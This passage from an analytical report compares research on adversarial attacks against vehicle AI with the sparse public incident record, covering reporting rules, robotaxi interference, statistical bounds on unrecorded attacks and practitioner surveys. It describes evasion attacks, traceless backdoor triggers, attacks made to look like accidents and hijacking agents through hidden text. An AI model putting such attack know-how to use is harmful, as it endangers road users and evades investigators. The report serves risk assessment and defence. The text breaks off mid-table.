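California's rules also let police officers report on the vehicles. From 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). An officer who watches a robotaxi run a stop sign can therefore create a record even if nobody is hurt. A customer's complaint or a message from the police can also prompt a federal crash report, but the company writes that report itself, whereas the officer makes the first record under California's rules. Because the officer is near the sign, they might also notice that someone has tampered with it, though they would have to think of examining it.

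The DMV can send a company a further notice demanding information about risky behaviour by its vehicles. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the same law firm, adds that the California duties overlap with the federal ones. This could help an investigator, because a braking event in the state's data might explain a crash in NHTSA's data. However, NHTSA would like states to align their requirements with its own.

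### European and international duties

UN Regulation 155, which the European Union and Japan apply but the United States does not, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a new type of vehicle. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles for attacks and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year, including relevant information on new attacks. They must also build in the means to analyse attempted and successful attacks afterwards. Because reporting does not require a crash, this is in principle the channel best suited to recording adversarial attacks.

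The regulation defines cybersecurity as the protection of vehicles and their functions from threats to electrical or electronic components, which may exclude an altered sign. Malware that edits a camera's images clearly threatens such a component, but a sticker on a sign defeats a function that depends on these components without altering any of them. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably include such an attack in its yearly report or leave it out. The regulation doesn't require a public version of the report, and outsiders generally cannot read it, so an approval authority might already know of attacks on perception that no researcher has heard of.

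The EU has a second channel for fully automated vehicles, under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe it as a way to use data collected in service to check whether an automated system remains safe. The manufacturer reports safety-relevant "occurrences", which need not be crashes, and cybersecurity is one of the categories. A company that recognised an attack could report it under that category, but one that didn't would probably report the event as a problem with the system's driving. The regulation doesn't cover ordinary driver assistance.

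Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, does not apply directly to the AI in approved road vehicles. The Act lists motor vehicles in Section B of its Annex I, among products that remain mainly under their own legislation. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to these products, and Article 73 is not among them. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. These requirements cover matters such as record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity, but not incident reporting, which is in a different chapter. Future vehicle rules could therefore require better logs of what an AI system did without adding the reporting duty in Article 73.

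Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2028 as the new date for the high-risk requirements on AI in the products listed in Annex I. Car makers will still not have to report AI incidents under Article 73 after that date, because the exclusion of vehicles has no end date. The other postponed date, 2 December 2027, applies to the uses of AI listed in Annex III, which include safety components for managing road traffic. If someone was seriously hurt because an attacker fooled an AI system that controls traffic lights, Article 73 could require a report, but it would not if the attacker had fooled the AI that a car uses to recognise the lights.

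### Why an investigation can miss an attack

Even a serious crash reported to every regulator may not be recognised as an attack, first because the physical evidence may disappear. An attacker can peel a sticker off a sign before anyone arrives, or a road crew can replace the sign without knowing it is evidence. Some triggers leave no trace at the scene. The backdoor described earlier was triggered by the speed and position of another car, so the trigger would be gone once that car drove away.

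Police officers are usually the first to collect evidence. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that officers' involvement often ends once they have recorded the scene, the damage, the interviews and any traffic violations. A deeper investigation has to put the events in order and work out which of them contributed to the crash. It may face a shortage of trained investigators, drivers who misunderstand their car's automation or blame it for their own mistakes, and designs that the manufacturer treats as trade secrets. Investigators may also need the manufacturer's help to read the data, even though its product is under investigation.

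Aviation has more experience with automation than the car industry, and its accident record gives investigators reason to look at the people using a system before they look for an attacker. Fernández Llorca and colleagues attribute autopilot-related accidents mainly to the interface between pilots and the autopilot, and to lack of supervision or misuse. An investigator who applies this experience to cars will first ask whether the driver was asleep or expected too much of the system. This is the right place to start because several crashes have happened this way, but the investigator may find a sufficient explanation before considering whether a road sign was altered.

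An error caused by an attack may also look like an ordinary fault. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its vehicles repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. She mentions no attacker, and there is no reason to suspect one. But if someone had covered a warning sign before one of these failures, the vehicle could have behaved the same way, and a company that already knew of a weakness at construction sites would have had little reason to look for a second cause.

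A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strongly the odds can favour an ordinary explanation. Suppose that one in 500 serious sign-reading errors results from an attack, so the initial odds are 1 to 499. An investigator then finds marks on the sign. Because many signs carry old stickers and graffiti, such marks are only 20 times as likely after an attack as after an ordinary error. The odds rise to 20 to 499, or about a 4% chance of an attack. A sensible investigator would call the crash an accident and would usually be right, but reasoning this way about every case would miss the few real attacks.

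Stronger evidence would have to come from the vehicle. An engineer could run the recorded images through the same version of the model, then repeat the test with the marks digitally removed. If removing the marks alone changed the model's output, the marks caused the error, though they might still be graffiti that wasn't meant as an attack. Recordings from other vehicles that passed the sign on the same day could show when the marks appeared. NHTSA notes that automated driving systems typically have several sensors and relatively advanced recording, so a robotaxi company could probably run these checks. A private car with driver assistance may have no recorded images to test.

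### Cones, crowds and false passengers

Interference with automated vehicles on public roads is well documented, but most of it is much cruder than anything in the research literature. The cases below come from *The Arizona Republic*, NPR, Reuters, the Associated Press, a passenger's published video, and an account by Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer who organised one of the events.

| Date and place | Act | Effect | Source |
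|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018, Chandler, Arizona | People threw stones at Waymo's test vans, slashed tyres and threatened a safety driver with a gun | Damage and interrupted tests | *The Arizona Republic* |
| Summer 2023, San Francisco | Activists put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis | The cars stopped until someone removed the cones | NPR |
| February 2024, San Francisco | A crowd broke a Waymo's windows and threw a firework inside | Fire destroyed the empty car | Reuters |
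| September 2024, San Francisco | Two men stood in front of a Waymo to demand a passenger's phone number | The car stayed where it was with the passenger inside | Passenger's video |
| June 2025, Los Angeles | People set Waymo cars on fire during protests over immigration raids | Cars destroyed and service suspended in the area | Associated Press |
| 2025, San Francisco | About 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at once | Cars filled the street and Waymo stopped serving the area until morning | Walz |

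In four of these six cases, nobody tried to affect what an AI model perceived. Stones and fire damage a vehicle whatever software it runs. The mass order went through the company's ordinary app, and every car went to the address its customer had chosen. Walz compared the prank to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with requests. The company's dispatch system may well have used learned models, but the prank did not depend on causing them to make errors.

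The two men who blocked the car came closer to exploiting its AI. They relied on the vehicle to detect them and not drive at them, and it did as they expected. An evasion attack would have had the opposite aim, such as making the vehicle fail to detect a person. Making robotaxis better at recognising pedestrians would protect them against evasion attacks but make blocking them more reliable. A company can respond to blocking by giving passengers quick access to help, or by letting the vehicle reverse when the road behind it is clear, but it cannot reasonably make the vehicle less likely to stop for people.

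The traffic cones are the hardest case to classify. Safe Street Rebel, an activist group that wanted fewer cars in San Francisco, put them on the bonnets of robotaxis to stop the vehicles moving while California was deciding whether to let Waymo and Cruise expand their paid services. According to NPR's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023), the activists needed only an empty robotaxi and a cone. They deliberately changed what the sensors detected, which resembles an evasion attack. But the cone was a real object, and a vehicle that cannot tell what is resting on it has good reason to stay still. The activists also did not need to know which component made the decision, or whether it was a learned model or a hand-written rule. The act is best described as deliberate interference, because calling it an adversarial attack would require evidence that a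 model had made a mistake.

Neither these accounts nor the regulators' documents describe a case from 2025 or 2026 in which someone used a sign, light or false signal to deceive a vehicle in public service. In the nearest event, which involved no attacker, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Many Waymo vehicles stopped at junctions, and the company suspended its service. The lights were off, so the cars were not misreading them. The incident suggests that someone who could switch off a district's traffic lights might disrupt a whole fleet without knowing anything about its perception models.

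Other drivers could interfere even more easily. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes Maxim Vovenko, a member of the public who responded to NHTSA's proposal for cyan lamps that would identify vehicles driving themselves. He warned that drivers who expect such a vehicle to yield might cut in front of it or brake sharply to force it to react. This is a prediction, not a recorded case, but it is plausible because a driver would only need to recognise the vehicle, and the lamps would make that easier.

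The reporting rules would treat these cases unevenly. NHTSA receives no report when a cone stops a robotaxi unless a crash follows, and even then it would normally receive none if another car hit the stationary vehicle and caused only minor damage. Under California's new rules, the same robotaxi would presumably count as an immobilised vehicle. The public knows about the 2023 protests, which predate those rules, mainly because the activists filmed themselves for publicity.

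### Cyberattacks that do not involve AI

Counts of automotive cyberattacks are much larger, but they mostly cover crimes that would be possible even if no car contained any AI. Upstream, a company that sells security monitoring for connected vehicles, counted 409 publicly reported incidents across the car and transport industry in 2024, up from 295 in 2023. Data breaches and ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, made up a large part of the total, and attackers often went through the servers that connect cars to their makers' apps. Upstream has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these incidents, although others had already made them public.

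The published total of 409 is not a reliable count of attacks on driving models. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2024) found that conventional security weaknesses seemed more common in practice than weaknesses specific to AI. They knew of no media reports or earlier research describing a poisoning incident involving vehicles. Pustozerova and colleagues report that attackers of AI systems in general overwhelmingly choose cheaper and more reliable methods, such as stolen passwords, over attacks optimised against a particular model.

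The interference with robotaxis fits this pattern. A cone, a stone or a phone was enough, and nobody needed to know how the vehicle's models worked. The usual result was a stopped or damaged car, and none of the six acts injured anyone by making a vehicle drive dangerously. This may be partly because protesters and pranksters wanted an audience, and a stationary robotaxi with a cone on its bonnet attracted one. Somebody who wanted to cause a crash and escape blame would choose a method for different reasons and try to leave nothing that a passer-by could film. The known cases are therefore good evidence about people who interfere openly, but much weaker evidence about anyone who wants the result to look like an accident.

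## How the research literature compares with the incident record

The public record includes incidents involving traffic cones, stones and prank bookings, but no confirmed case of someone deceiving a driverless vehicle's models in traffic. Yet new research on deceiving AI models appears every day. Interpreting this contrast requires knowing what the papers study and how many attacks could happen without any of them being recorded.

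### Counting the papers

The best-known count comes from a list of papers on adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks, that the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini kept for years. Carlini (2018) calls the list "unfiltered" in a reading guide for newcomers, so inclusion does not indicate quality. The guide, last updated in November 2019, puts the total at more than 1,000. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 papers over six years in the wider field of machine-learning security in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*.

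A research group at Waseda University now continues Carlini's list automatically, using a classifier trained on the original entries. The classifier gives each word in a paper a weight, which is high if the word is frequent there and rare elsewhere, and combines the weights into a score between 0 and 100%. Every new paper on the preprint server arXiv that scores at least 40% goes on the list. In testing, the classifier scored a paper that belonged on the list higher than one that did not 99.8% of the time. It added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about eight a day, bringing the total for the two lists to 16,503.

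That total overstates the number of attacks. Many entries describe defences, benchmarks or mathematical results, and many others concern chatbots. Because the classifier works from vocabulary, some entries near the 40% cut-off have little to do with the subject. The August 2026 entries include a paper on a "General Lotto Game" and another on improving image generation, where "adversarial" names a training technique. The test result does not show how common such entries are, because irrelevant papers vastly outnumber relevant ones on arXiv and even a low error rate can admit a fair number of them.

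Waseda's second list covers attacks on and defences of "physical AI", meaning self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and other AI systems that act through a machine. It goes back to 2013 and sorts papers by type of machine. Unlike the first list, it includes security work that involves no adversarial examples, so dividing its number of driving papers by the 16,503 would not give a true share.

Judging roughly by title, about 2% of the 226 papers from August 2026 on the first list concern autonomous vehicles. Four titles mention autonomous driving or autonomous vehicles, and a fifth concerns the detailed maps that such vehicles use. With so few papers, chance alone could plausibly put the figure anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 5%. Titles probably also undercount, because a paper on detecting pedestrians may use driving data without mentioning it in the title. If 2% held for both lists, they would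 contain about 330 papers on vehicles. Only two of the five August titles describe an attack, one on a vehicle's calibration and one on its map-building. The other three are about more robust perception or safer driving.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues retrieved 9,748 papers for vehicles alone, but their search was much broader. A defensible count of "papers on attacking self-driving cars" could therefore be a few hundred or nearly ten thousand, depending on what is included.

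### Papers, incidents and company policies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared the topics of research with those of real incidents. They also examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which set out what kinds of security flaw outsiders may report and whether the company will pay for them. For the incidents, they took 1,130 entries from the AIID up to December 2024 and kept the 320 that involved companies in their sample. For research, they classified 359 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. (Their abstract gives 260 papers, but the methods section gives 359.)

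| Collection | What dominates it | What it probably over-represents |
|---|---|---|
| 359 conference papers | Adversarial examples, poisoning and model extraction (copying a model by querying it), together over half | Technical security, which is what these conferences publish |
| 320 AIID incidents | Discrimination and toxic content (26%), failures and limitations of AI systems (25%), misinformation (15%) | Events that attract press coverage |
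| 264 vendors' policies | Unauthorised access to data, broken authorisation and model extraction, which vendors nearly always accept if they mention them | Flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs |

Adversarial examples and model theft account for less than 10% of the incidents. Piao and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the incidents and the research literature to news coverage. Misinformation is meant to attract attention and gets coverage because it is of political interest, whereas a company may quietly fix a technical weakness or never notice the attacker. The incident figures therefore understate attacks by an unknown amount, but under-reporting would have to be enormous to explain the whole difference.

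Only 18% of the vendors mention AI flaws in their policies. Adversarial examples appear just five times, four times as accepted and once as refused. Thirty-six percent of the vendors have no channel for reporting any kind of flaw, so a researcher who managed to fool one of their models might have nobody to tell. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor accepted reports of such attacks until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did.

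Piao and colleagues describe steep recent growth in all three collections. The evidence is convincing for incidents, because 45% of them date from 2023 and 2024 in a series that begins in 2011. It is much weaker for research. Those two years account for 46% of the papers, but the collection covers only five years, so constant output would have given 40%. Going by these figures, security conferences published at a fairly even pace while incidents multiplied.

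The comparison offers little evidence about vehicles. Piao and colleagues chose vendors from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner, and their definition centres on large AI models, generative-AI apps and the infrastructure for training models. They would have excluded a crash involving a car maker outside those lists, along with the other 810 incidents. They present this part of their study as less precise than the rest.

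### Why papers per incident is a bad measure

The ratio of papers to incidents has no clear meaning, so it does not measure how exaggerated the threat is. For adversarial attacks on vehicles in traffic, the ratio cannot be calculated because there are no confirmed incidents.

A single paper may describe a defence, ten attacks on the same model, or a weakness that twenty earlier papers had already found, so the number of papers is not a count of attacks. It depends on how many researchers work in a field and what journals and conferences will publish, neither of which has much to do with how many criminals are interested in such attacks. The incident count leaves out successful attacks that endangered nobody.

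Research papers and incident reports also tend to cover different systems. Researchers need models that they can obtain and query thousands of times, so they often work on public image classifiers. Incidents come from products that people use, and in recent years those have very often been chatbots. We can therefore infer little about the level of danger from many papers about one kind of system and few incidents with another.

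### What has to happen before an attack is on record

It is more useful to ask what lies between an attempt and an entry in the record. The expected number of recorded attacks is a product of four terms:

R = A × s × r × p

Here A is the number of attempts, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, r the chance that somebody recognises a successful attempt as an attack, and p the chance that a recognised attack reaches the public record. The formula leaves out failed attempts that someone notices, some of which the AIID accepts, so the real number could be slightly higher.

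Very different numbers of attacks can produce the same incident record. Suppose there are 20 attempts, half succeed, investigators recognise one success in ten, and companies report half of those. The expected number on record is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If there is instead a single attempt with an even chance of success, and a success would certainly be recognised and reported, the expected number is also 0.5. Attackers have fooled vehicles ten times in the first case and at most once in the second, but in both cases the databases are at least as likely to be empty as not.

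Experiments can measure s, at least under experimental conditions, but the research literature offers little information about the other three terms, A, r and p. More papers showing that attacks can succeed would not help estimate them. The usual explanations for the scarcity of recorded attacks mostly concern these three terms.

### Cheaper options, hidden attacks or too few targets

One explanation is that people who want to disrupt a vehicle have easier ways to do it, which makes A small. If so, disruption should be crude even where researchers have published more sophisticated methods, and attacks on AI models should appear first where they take almost no effort. The evidence fits both predictions well. In the known cases of interference with robotaxis, people used cones, fireworks or an app, and jailbreaking a chatbot, which requires only typing, is among the most common real attacks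 on AI. Anderson also reported, after a trial attack on Microsoft's own machine-learning systems, that access controls and permissions were still the systems' most important protection. Someone who gets past those controls may not need to fool the model.

But crude interference is also much easier to see than an altered sign, so its dominance in the record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose altered signs had fooled vehicles as often as people carried out the six crude acts described earlier, but only one altered-sign attack in twenty was recognised and reported. The expected number on record would be 6 × 0.05 = 0.3, and the chance of finding none would be about 74%. A record of six crude acts and no altered signs is to be expected if altered-sign attacks are rare, but it would not be surprising if they were as common as crude ones.

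Attacks may be happening unseen because r or p is small. This explanation is hard to refute because an empty record fits it, so it deserves to be taken seriously only if it also predicts something else. If it is correct, unexplained failures should cluster around particular signs or junctions, and engineers who search old recordings for tampering should find some. Recorded attacks should also rise when reporting rules become stricter, even if attackers behave as before. California's broader reporting rules of April 2026 offer a chance to check this last prediction.

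So far there is little direct evidence of hidden attacks. The two vehicle errors that respondents described to Grosse and colleagues might have been attacks, but both respondents doubted it. Hidden attacks also cannot explain the absence of attackers who want publicity. The activists with traffic cones filmed themselves, and a group that could stop robotaxis with a printed pattern would have had good reason to do the same. Hidden attacks are most plausible when the attacker wants a failure to look like an accident.

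A third possibility is that there have been few targets worth attacking, which would also make A small. Unlike the advantage of a cheaper method, this shortage would end as more robotaxis are deployed. If this is the reason, attacks should become more common as deployment grows, starting in the cities with the most vehicles.

AI agents offer a partial precedent. Pustozerova and colleagues describe the rapid deployment of agents alongside a growing number of attacks and incidents, and list catalogued security flaws in widely used products such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Attackers evidently do take an interest in AI once it can reach valuable data. However, the precedent doesn't cleanly separate the explanations, because agents became valuable targets at a time when they were also easy to attack. An attacker can sometimes hijack an agent with a few sentences hidden in a document.

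A shortage of targets explains the lack of recorded adversarial attacks on road vehicles less well each year. Cars with driver assistance have been on the road for much longer than robotaxis and in far greater numbers, although a supervising driver makes the result of an attack less certain. Robotaxis have been common enough in San Francisco to attract protesters, vandals and pranksters. These people had a worthwhile target but used other methods, which supports the explanation that attackers have easier options, at least for those who act openly. For covert attackers, either explanation remains possible, and deciding between them depends largely on how many attacks could have gone unrecorded.

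### How many attacks could an empty record hide?

There is a standard way to put a limit on the frequency of something that nobody has observed. Let λ be the number of successful attacks per mile and n the number of miles driven. Let d be the fraction of successful attacks that would reach the record, so that d = r × p. If attacks happen independently of one another and at a steady rate, the number on record follows a Poisson distribution with mean dλn, and the chance of recording none is

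P(none) = e^(−dλn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−dλn) = 0.05 gives dλn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and therefore

λ ≤ 3/(d·n)

At any higher rate, an empty record would occur less than one time in twenty. If every attack is recorded, d is 1 and the bound is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Waymo's latest published figure, more than 200 million driverless miles as of 2026, is a reasonable choice for n. The table compares it with a round 100 million, on the assumption that no adversarial attack was recorded in Waymo's miles.

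| Miles without a recorded attack | Bound if every attack is recorded (d = 1) | If half are (d = 0.5) | If one in twenty is (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3 per 100 million miles | 6 per 100 million miles | 60 per 100 million miles |
| 200 million | 1.5 per 100 million miles | 3 per 100 million miles | 30 per 100 million miles |

Doubling the mileage halves the possible rate of attacks but doesn't change the possible total. With d at 0.05, there could have been up to 60 successful attacks in 200 million miles, the same as in 100 million. If one attempt in ten succeeded, there could have been up to 600 attempts. The uncertainty about d therefore matters far more than another 100 million miles of driving.

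Nobody has published a value for d, and the 0.05 here is only an illustration. A company could estimate r, one part of d, for its own reviews. It could add altered signs to recordings of real drives, mix these with ordinary recordings, and count how many of the altered ones its reviewers flag without having been warned. This test would not measure p, which depends on whether the company would tell anyone.

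An empty record can be evidence that few attacks have succeeded, even when d, the chance that a successful attack is recorded, is unknown. If there had been one successful attack with an even chance of being recorded, the chance of an empty record would be 50%. If there had been 40, each with a one in twenty chance of being recorded, it would be about 13%. An empty record therefore makes the first case almost four times as likely, relative to the second, as it was before. But if each of the 40 attacks had only a one in a hundred chance of being recorded, the chance of an empty record would be 67%, and finding one would no longer favour the first case.

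Miles are also the wrong unit for some attacks. A single altered sign might fool fifty passing cars in an afternoon, so those errors would not be independent, and a fleet that drives the same streets every day passes far fewer different signs than its mileage suggests. A backdoor placed during training affects every vehicle that runs the model, so the relevant unit is the number of models the company has trained and released, which may be quite small. If ten releases had passed without a known backdoor, and the company would have detected any that existed, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of a backdoor would be 26% per release (the approximation 3/n gives 30%). If the company would detect only one backdoor in twenty, ten clean releases would set no limit on that chance.

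The assumption that attacks occur at a steady rate is the hardest to defend. A steady rate is reasonable for burst tyres, which happen at random, but an attacker can wait until a method is reliable, try it where nobody is watching, and repeat it as soon as it works. A software update can also make a fleet vulnerable to an attack that failed the week before. If the rate of attacks was close to zero for 200 million miles because nobody had a practical method or a good enough reason, those miles put no upper limit on the rate once somebody has both.

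## What practitioners report about attacks

Companies don't always publish the attacks they discover on their AI systems, so the people who build and protect these systems may know of attacks that no database contains. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed these practitioners since 2020. Few respondents work on vehicles, and they could all report only attacks they had noticed, but nobody has a more direct measurement of how often attacks happen.

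### Early interviews and a first count

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a Microsoft study, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. The findings cover how the organisations protected their models and which attack they thought would hurt them most, but include no count of past attacks.

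Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools (the figure in the paper's introduction is 25 of 28). One security analyst called such attacks "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the worst threat, six chose model stealing and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as altered signs. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that this last result may reflect the sample, because none of the organisations had anything like cars or drones.

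In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues also asked about experience of attacks. They recruited respondents through their own contacts, then by sending direct messages to members of online communities for machine-learning practitioners. The questionnaire was anonymous, and respondents were not paid. Of the 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) said somebody had circumvented their AI-based workflows, products or systems, and eight of these said it had happened more than four times. The respondents then described what had happened.

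| Description | Respondents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | Job seekers spamming a recruitment system; two cases of vehicles misreading images |
| Poisoning | 2 | Workers sabotaging the labels on training data |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 | Improper access to data |
| Ordinary cyberattack | 4 | Criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency |
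| Nothing usable | 9 | "No details" |

The 17.3% figure therefore greatly overstates how many respondents had seen an attack on a model. Only five (3.6%) described one, and two of those described the doubtful vehicle errors discussed earlier. Excluding those two leaves about 2% of the sample. If all nine respondents who gave no usable description had also seen real attacks on a model, the share would rise to about 9%.

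The most detailed of the five descriptions was of an attack that involved no technical skill. Employees of a partner company who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. According to Grosse and colleagues, Bieringer and colleagues had also found rudimentary attacks in 15 earlier interviews.

About half of respondents rated the likelihood of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. The most common reasons for dismissing evasion attacks were that an attacker could not reach the model's inputs (11 replies), that the attack did not apply to the respondent's use of AI (10), and that nobody would have a reason to try (7). The first reason would hardly apply to a car maker, because its cars' cameras take their input from public streets.

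### How much access systems give

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked about access as well as events, to check whether real AI systems give outsiders the access that research papers assume. Between April and July 2023 they recruited 271 practitioners through social media, personal contacts and online communities, again without payment. They excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. About half of the respondents had models in production.

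The survey covered six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference. The last two extract information about the training data. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in that data, and attribute inference reveals a general property of it. The table shows what access each attack requires and how many respondents said their systems give third parties that access.

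| Attack | What the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Access to the training data and a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | A way to submit inputs, and the model's parameters | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | A way to submit inputs and, for many methods, to see the outputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | A way to submit inputs and see the outputs | 35.3% |
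| Membership inference | A way to submit inputs and see the outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

(The three figures near 35% differ slightly because the authors combined different questions for each attack.)

Each of the six threat models applied to at least some of the systems. The figures for poisoning and backdoors are probably too low, because an attacker can also tamper with data before a company collects it. Of the respondents who said outsiders could not reach their training data, fewer than half also said that none of it came from public sources. Among all respondents, 48% adapted models trained by someone else, which could already contain a backdoor.

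The second finding is that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice. White-box evasion requires knowledge that only one system in 25 exposes. In a review of poisoning research used for comparison, 13 of 16 papers altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, and 30% used no public data. The same applies to queries, the inputs a black-box attacker submits to learn how a model behaves. Eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion needed 100 to 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range.

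The mismatch over queries is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries will also work on a system that allows 100,000 or sets no limit. The reported figures add up to about 24% of respondents allowing at least 1,000 queries. An attack needing fewer than 100 could work on between 28.8% and 44.4% of the systems, depending on how many it needed. Research has therefore exaggerated attackers' access to models and training data more than their access to queries.

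Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of exposed systems may help explain why so few AI security incidents are known. This is plausible for poisoning and white-box evasion, but much less convincing for black-box evasion, which more than a third of the systems allow. A shortage of attacks on those systems must have some other cause.

The figures also apply poorly to vehicles. The survey asked how many outputs a third party could query, and a car maker could truthfully reply "none" even though anyone can put a marked sign in front of a car's cameras. The survey measured only the channels that practitioners know about, and the paper acknowledges that real exposure may be higher. The closest match to a car facing a roadside attacker is perhaps the 7.4% of systems that accept outside inputs but show no outputs, because someone who marks a sign can watch what a passing car does but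 cannot see its model's output. For such cases the paper recommends more research on how well attacks transfer between models.

### Who answers, and what they can recognise

All these respondents were volunteers, which can distort the results in both directions. Nine people whom Grosse and colleagues approached for the 2022 survey declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had not met the problem or did not find it relevant. When people who have never seen an attack decline, the share of respondents who have seen one rises. Another person declined for confidentiality reasons, and that share falls when people who have seen an attack decline because they cannot discuss it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, since most people who ignore a survey give no reason. Confidentiality probably matters most for serious attacks, so a survey is more likely to miss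 those than minor ones.

The 2022 survey also included 35 academics with no industry experience, who had little chance to see an attack on a deployed product. The authors accept that including them may have made attacks look rarer than they are.

Recognizing attacks is harder. The survey included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data supposedly deletes the model, and some respondents reported high concern about it. As a group, respondents rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, so they could usually, but not always, tell the difference. One respondent described a model that got worse because a badly configured filter left its training data dominated by a single family of malware. The result resembled poisoning, and the respondent might have reported an attack if nobody had found the problem with the filter.

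If recognising an attack takes special knowledge, respondents with that knowledge should report more attacks. The 40 who said they knew about adversarial machine learning did not report significantly more attacks than the other 99. This is only weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference, because 24 positive answers are too few to reveal a moderate effect.

Estimates of hidden attacks lack a figure for how likely practitioners are to notice an attack. The 2023 survey asked respondents to rate this likelihood for their own AI from 1 to 100. Their answers averaged 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, and Grosse and colleagues dropped the question because it was uninformative. Random answers would have produced much the same pattern. Practitioners evidently have no firm idea how many attacks they miss, so researchers cannot learn the number by asking them.

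None of these studies was designed to survey the engineers who secure vehicles. About 25 respondents to the 2023 survey (9.2%) worked for car companies or their suppliers, but the paper does not report their answers separately. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) includes more recent interviews with industry professionals. Its hypotheses concern what influences their worries, how they educate themselves, and whether time, money and ethics affect the adoption of security practices. These questions are useful for planning training but do not cover how often attacks occur.

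### What attackers did

Collecting incidents one at a time gives more detail than a survey. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) built a database of 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and newly collected cases. They built it because published reports usually omit the details about the company and its application that are needed to investigate attackers' motives properly. For each incident, they examined the attacker's target and goal, the causes, contributing factors and possible remedies.

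Many of the incidents happened because an organisation had not followed established practice in security or privacy. Access control might have given some protection against the direct attacks on AI. These findings agree with the 2022 survey, in which data breaches and ordinary cyberattacks outnumbered attacks on models by ten to five. The abstract of the 2024 study does not give the number of direct attacks or mention vehicles. Even with that number, a collection of 32 cases, some of them already public, could not show how common direct attacks are.

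Automatic system records are better evidence in one respect, because they do not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to talk. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, used such records to study phishing, in which criminals build fake web pages to steal passwords. The gradient in the title measures how a model's output changes as each part of its input changes. Many research attacks use it to calculate which change to the input will do the most damage.

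The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, which gave two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In their 2023 conference slides, they say they found no evidence in the database of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then turned to a security company whose detector uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through these for possible adversarial examples and stopped after about 4,600 pages, when they had found 100 candidates.

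Those 100 pages used simple tricks. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped part of the image. Sixteen left out the company's name, 13 left out the logo, and six had neither. Some of these methods are decades old and work by preventing software from reading the text in an image. They don't require computing gradients, and the paper concludes that attackers would naturally choose them over methods that take more computation.

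The conclusion is reasonable, but the study would have missed the most successful attacks, because these make the detector confident that a page is harmless and the study looked only at uncertain cases. The authors also selected candidates by eye, and the changes made in research attacks are often too faint to see. They admit that they cannot rule out that attackers used gradients, since only the attacker knows how a page was made. The study is therefore strong evidence that simple tricks are common, but it does little to show that attackers don't also use sophisticated ones.

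It also does not show that attackers avoid attacking AI models. Blurring a logo so that a classifier misses it is an evasion attack, even though it needs no mathematics. The equivalent on a road would be a dirty or partly covered sign, which few papers would present as a new attack.

In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they used.

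| Place | Queries | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|
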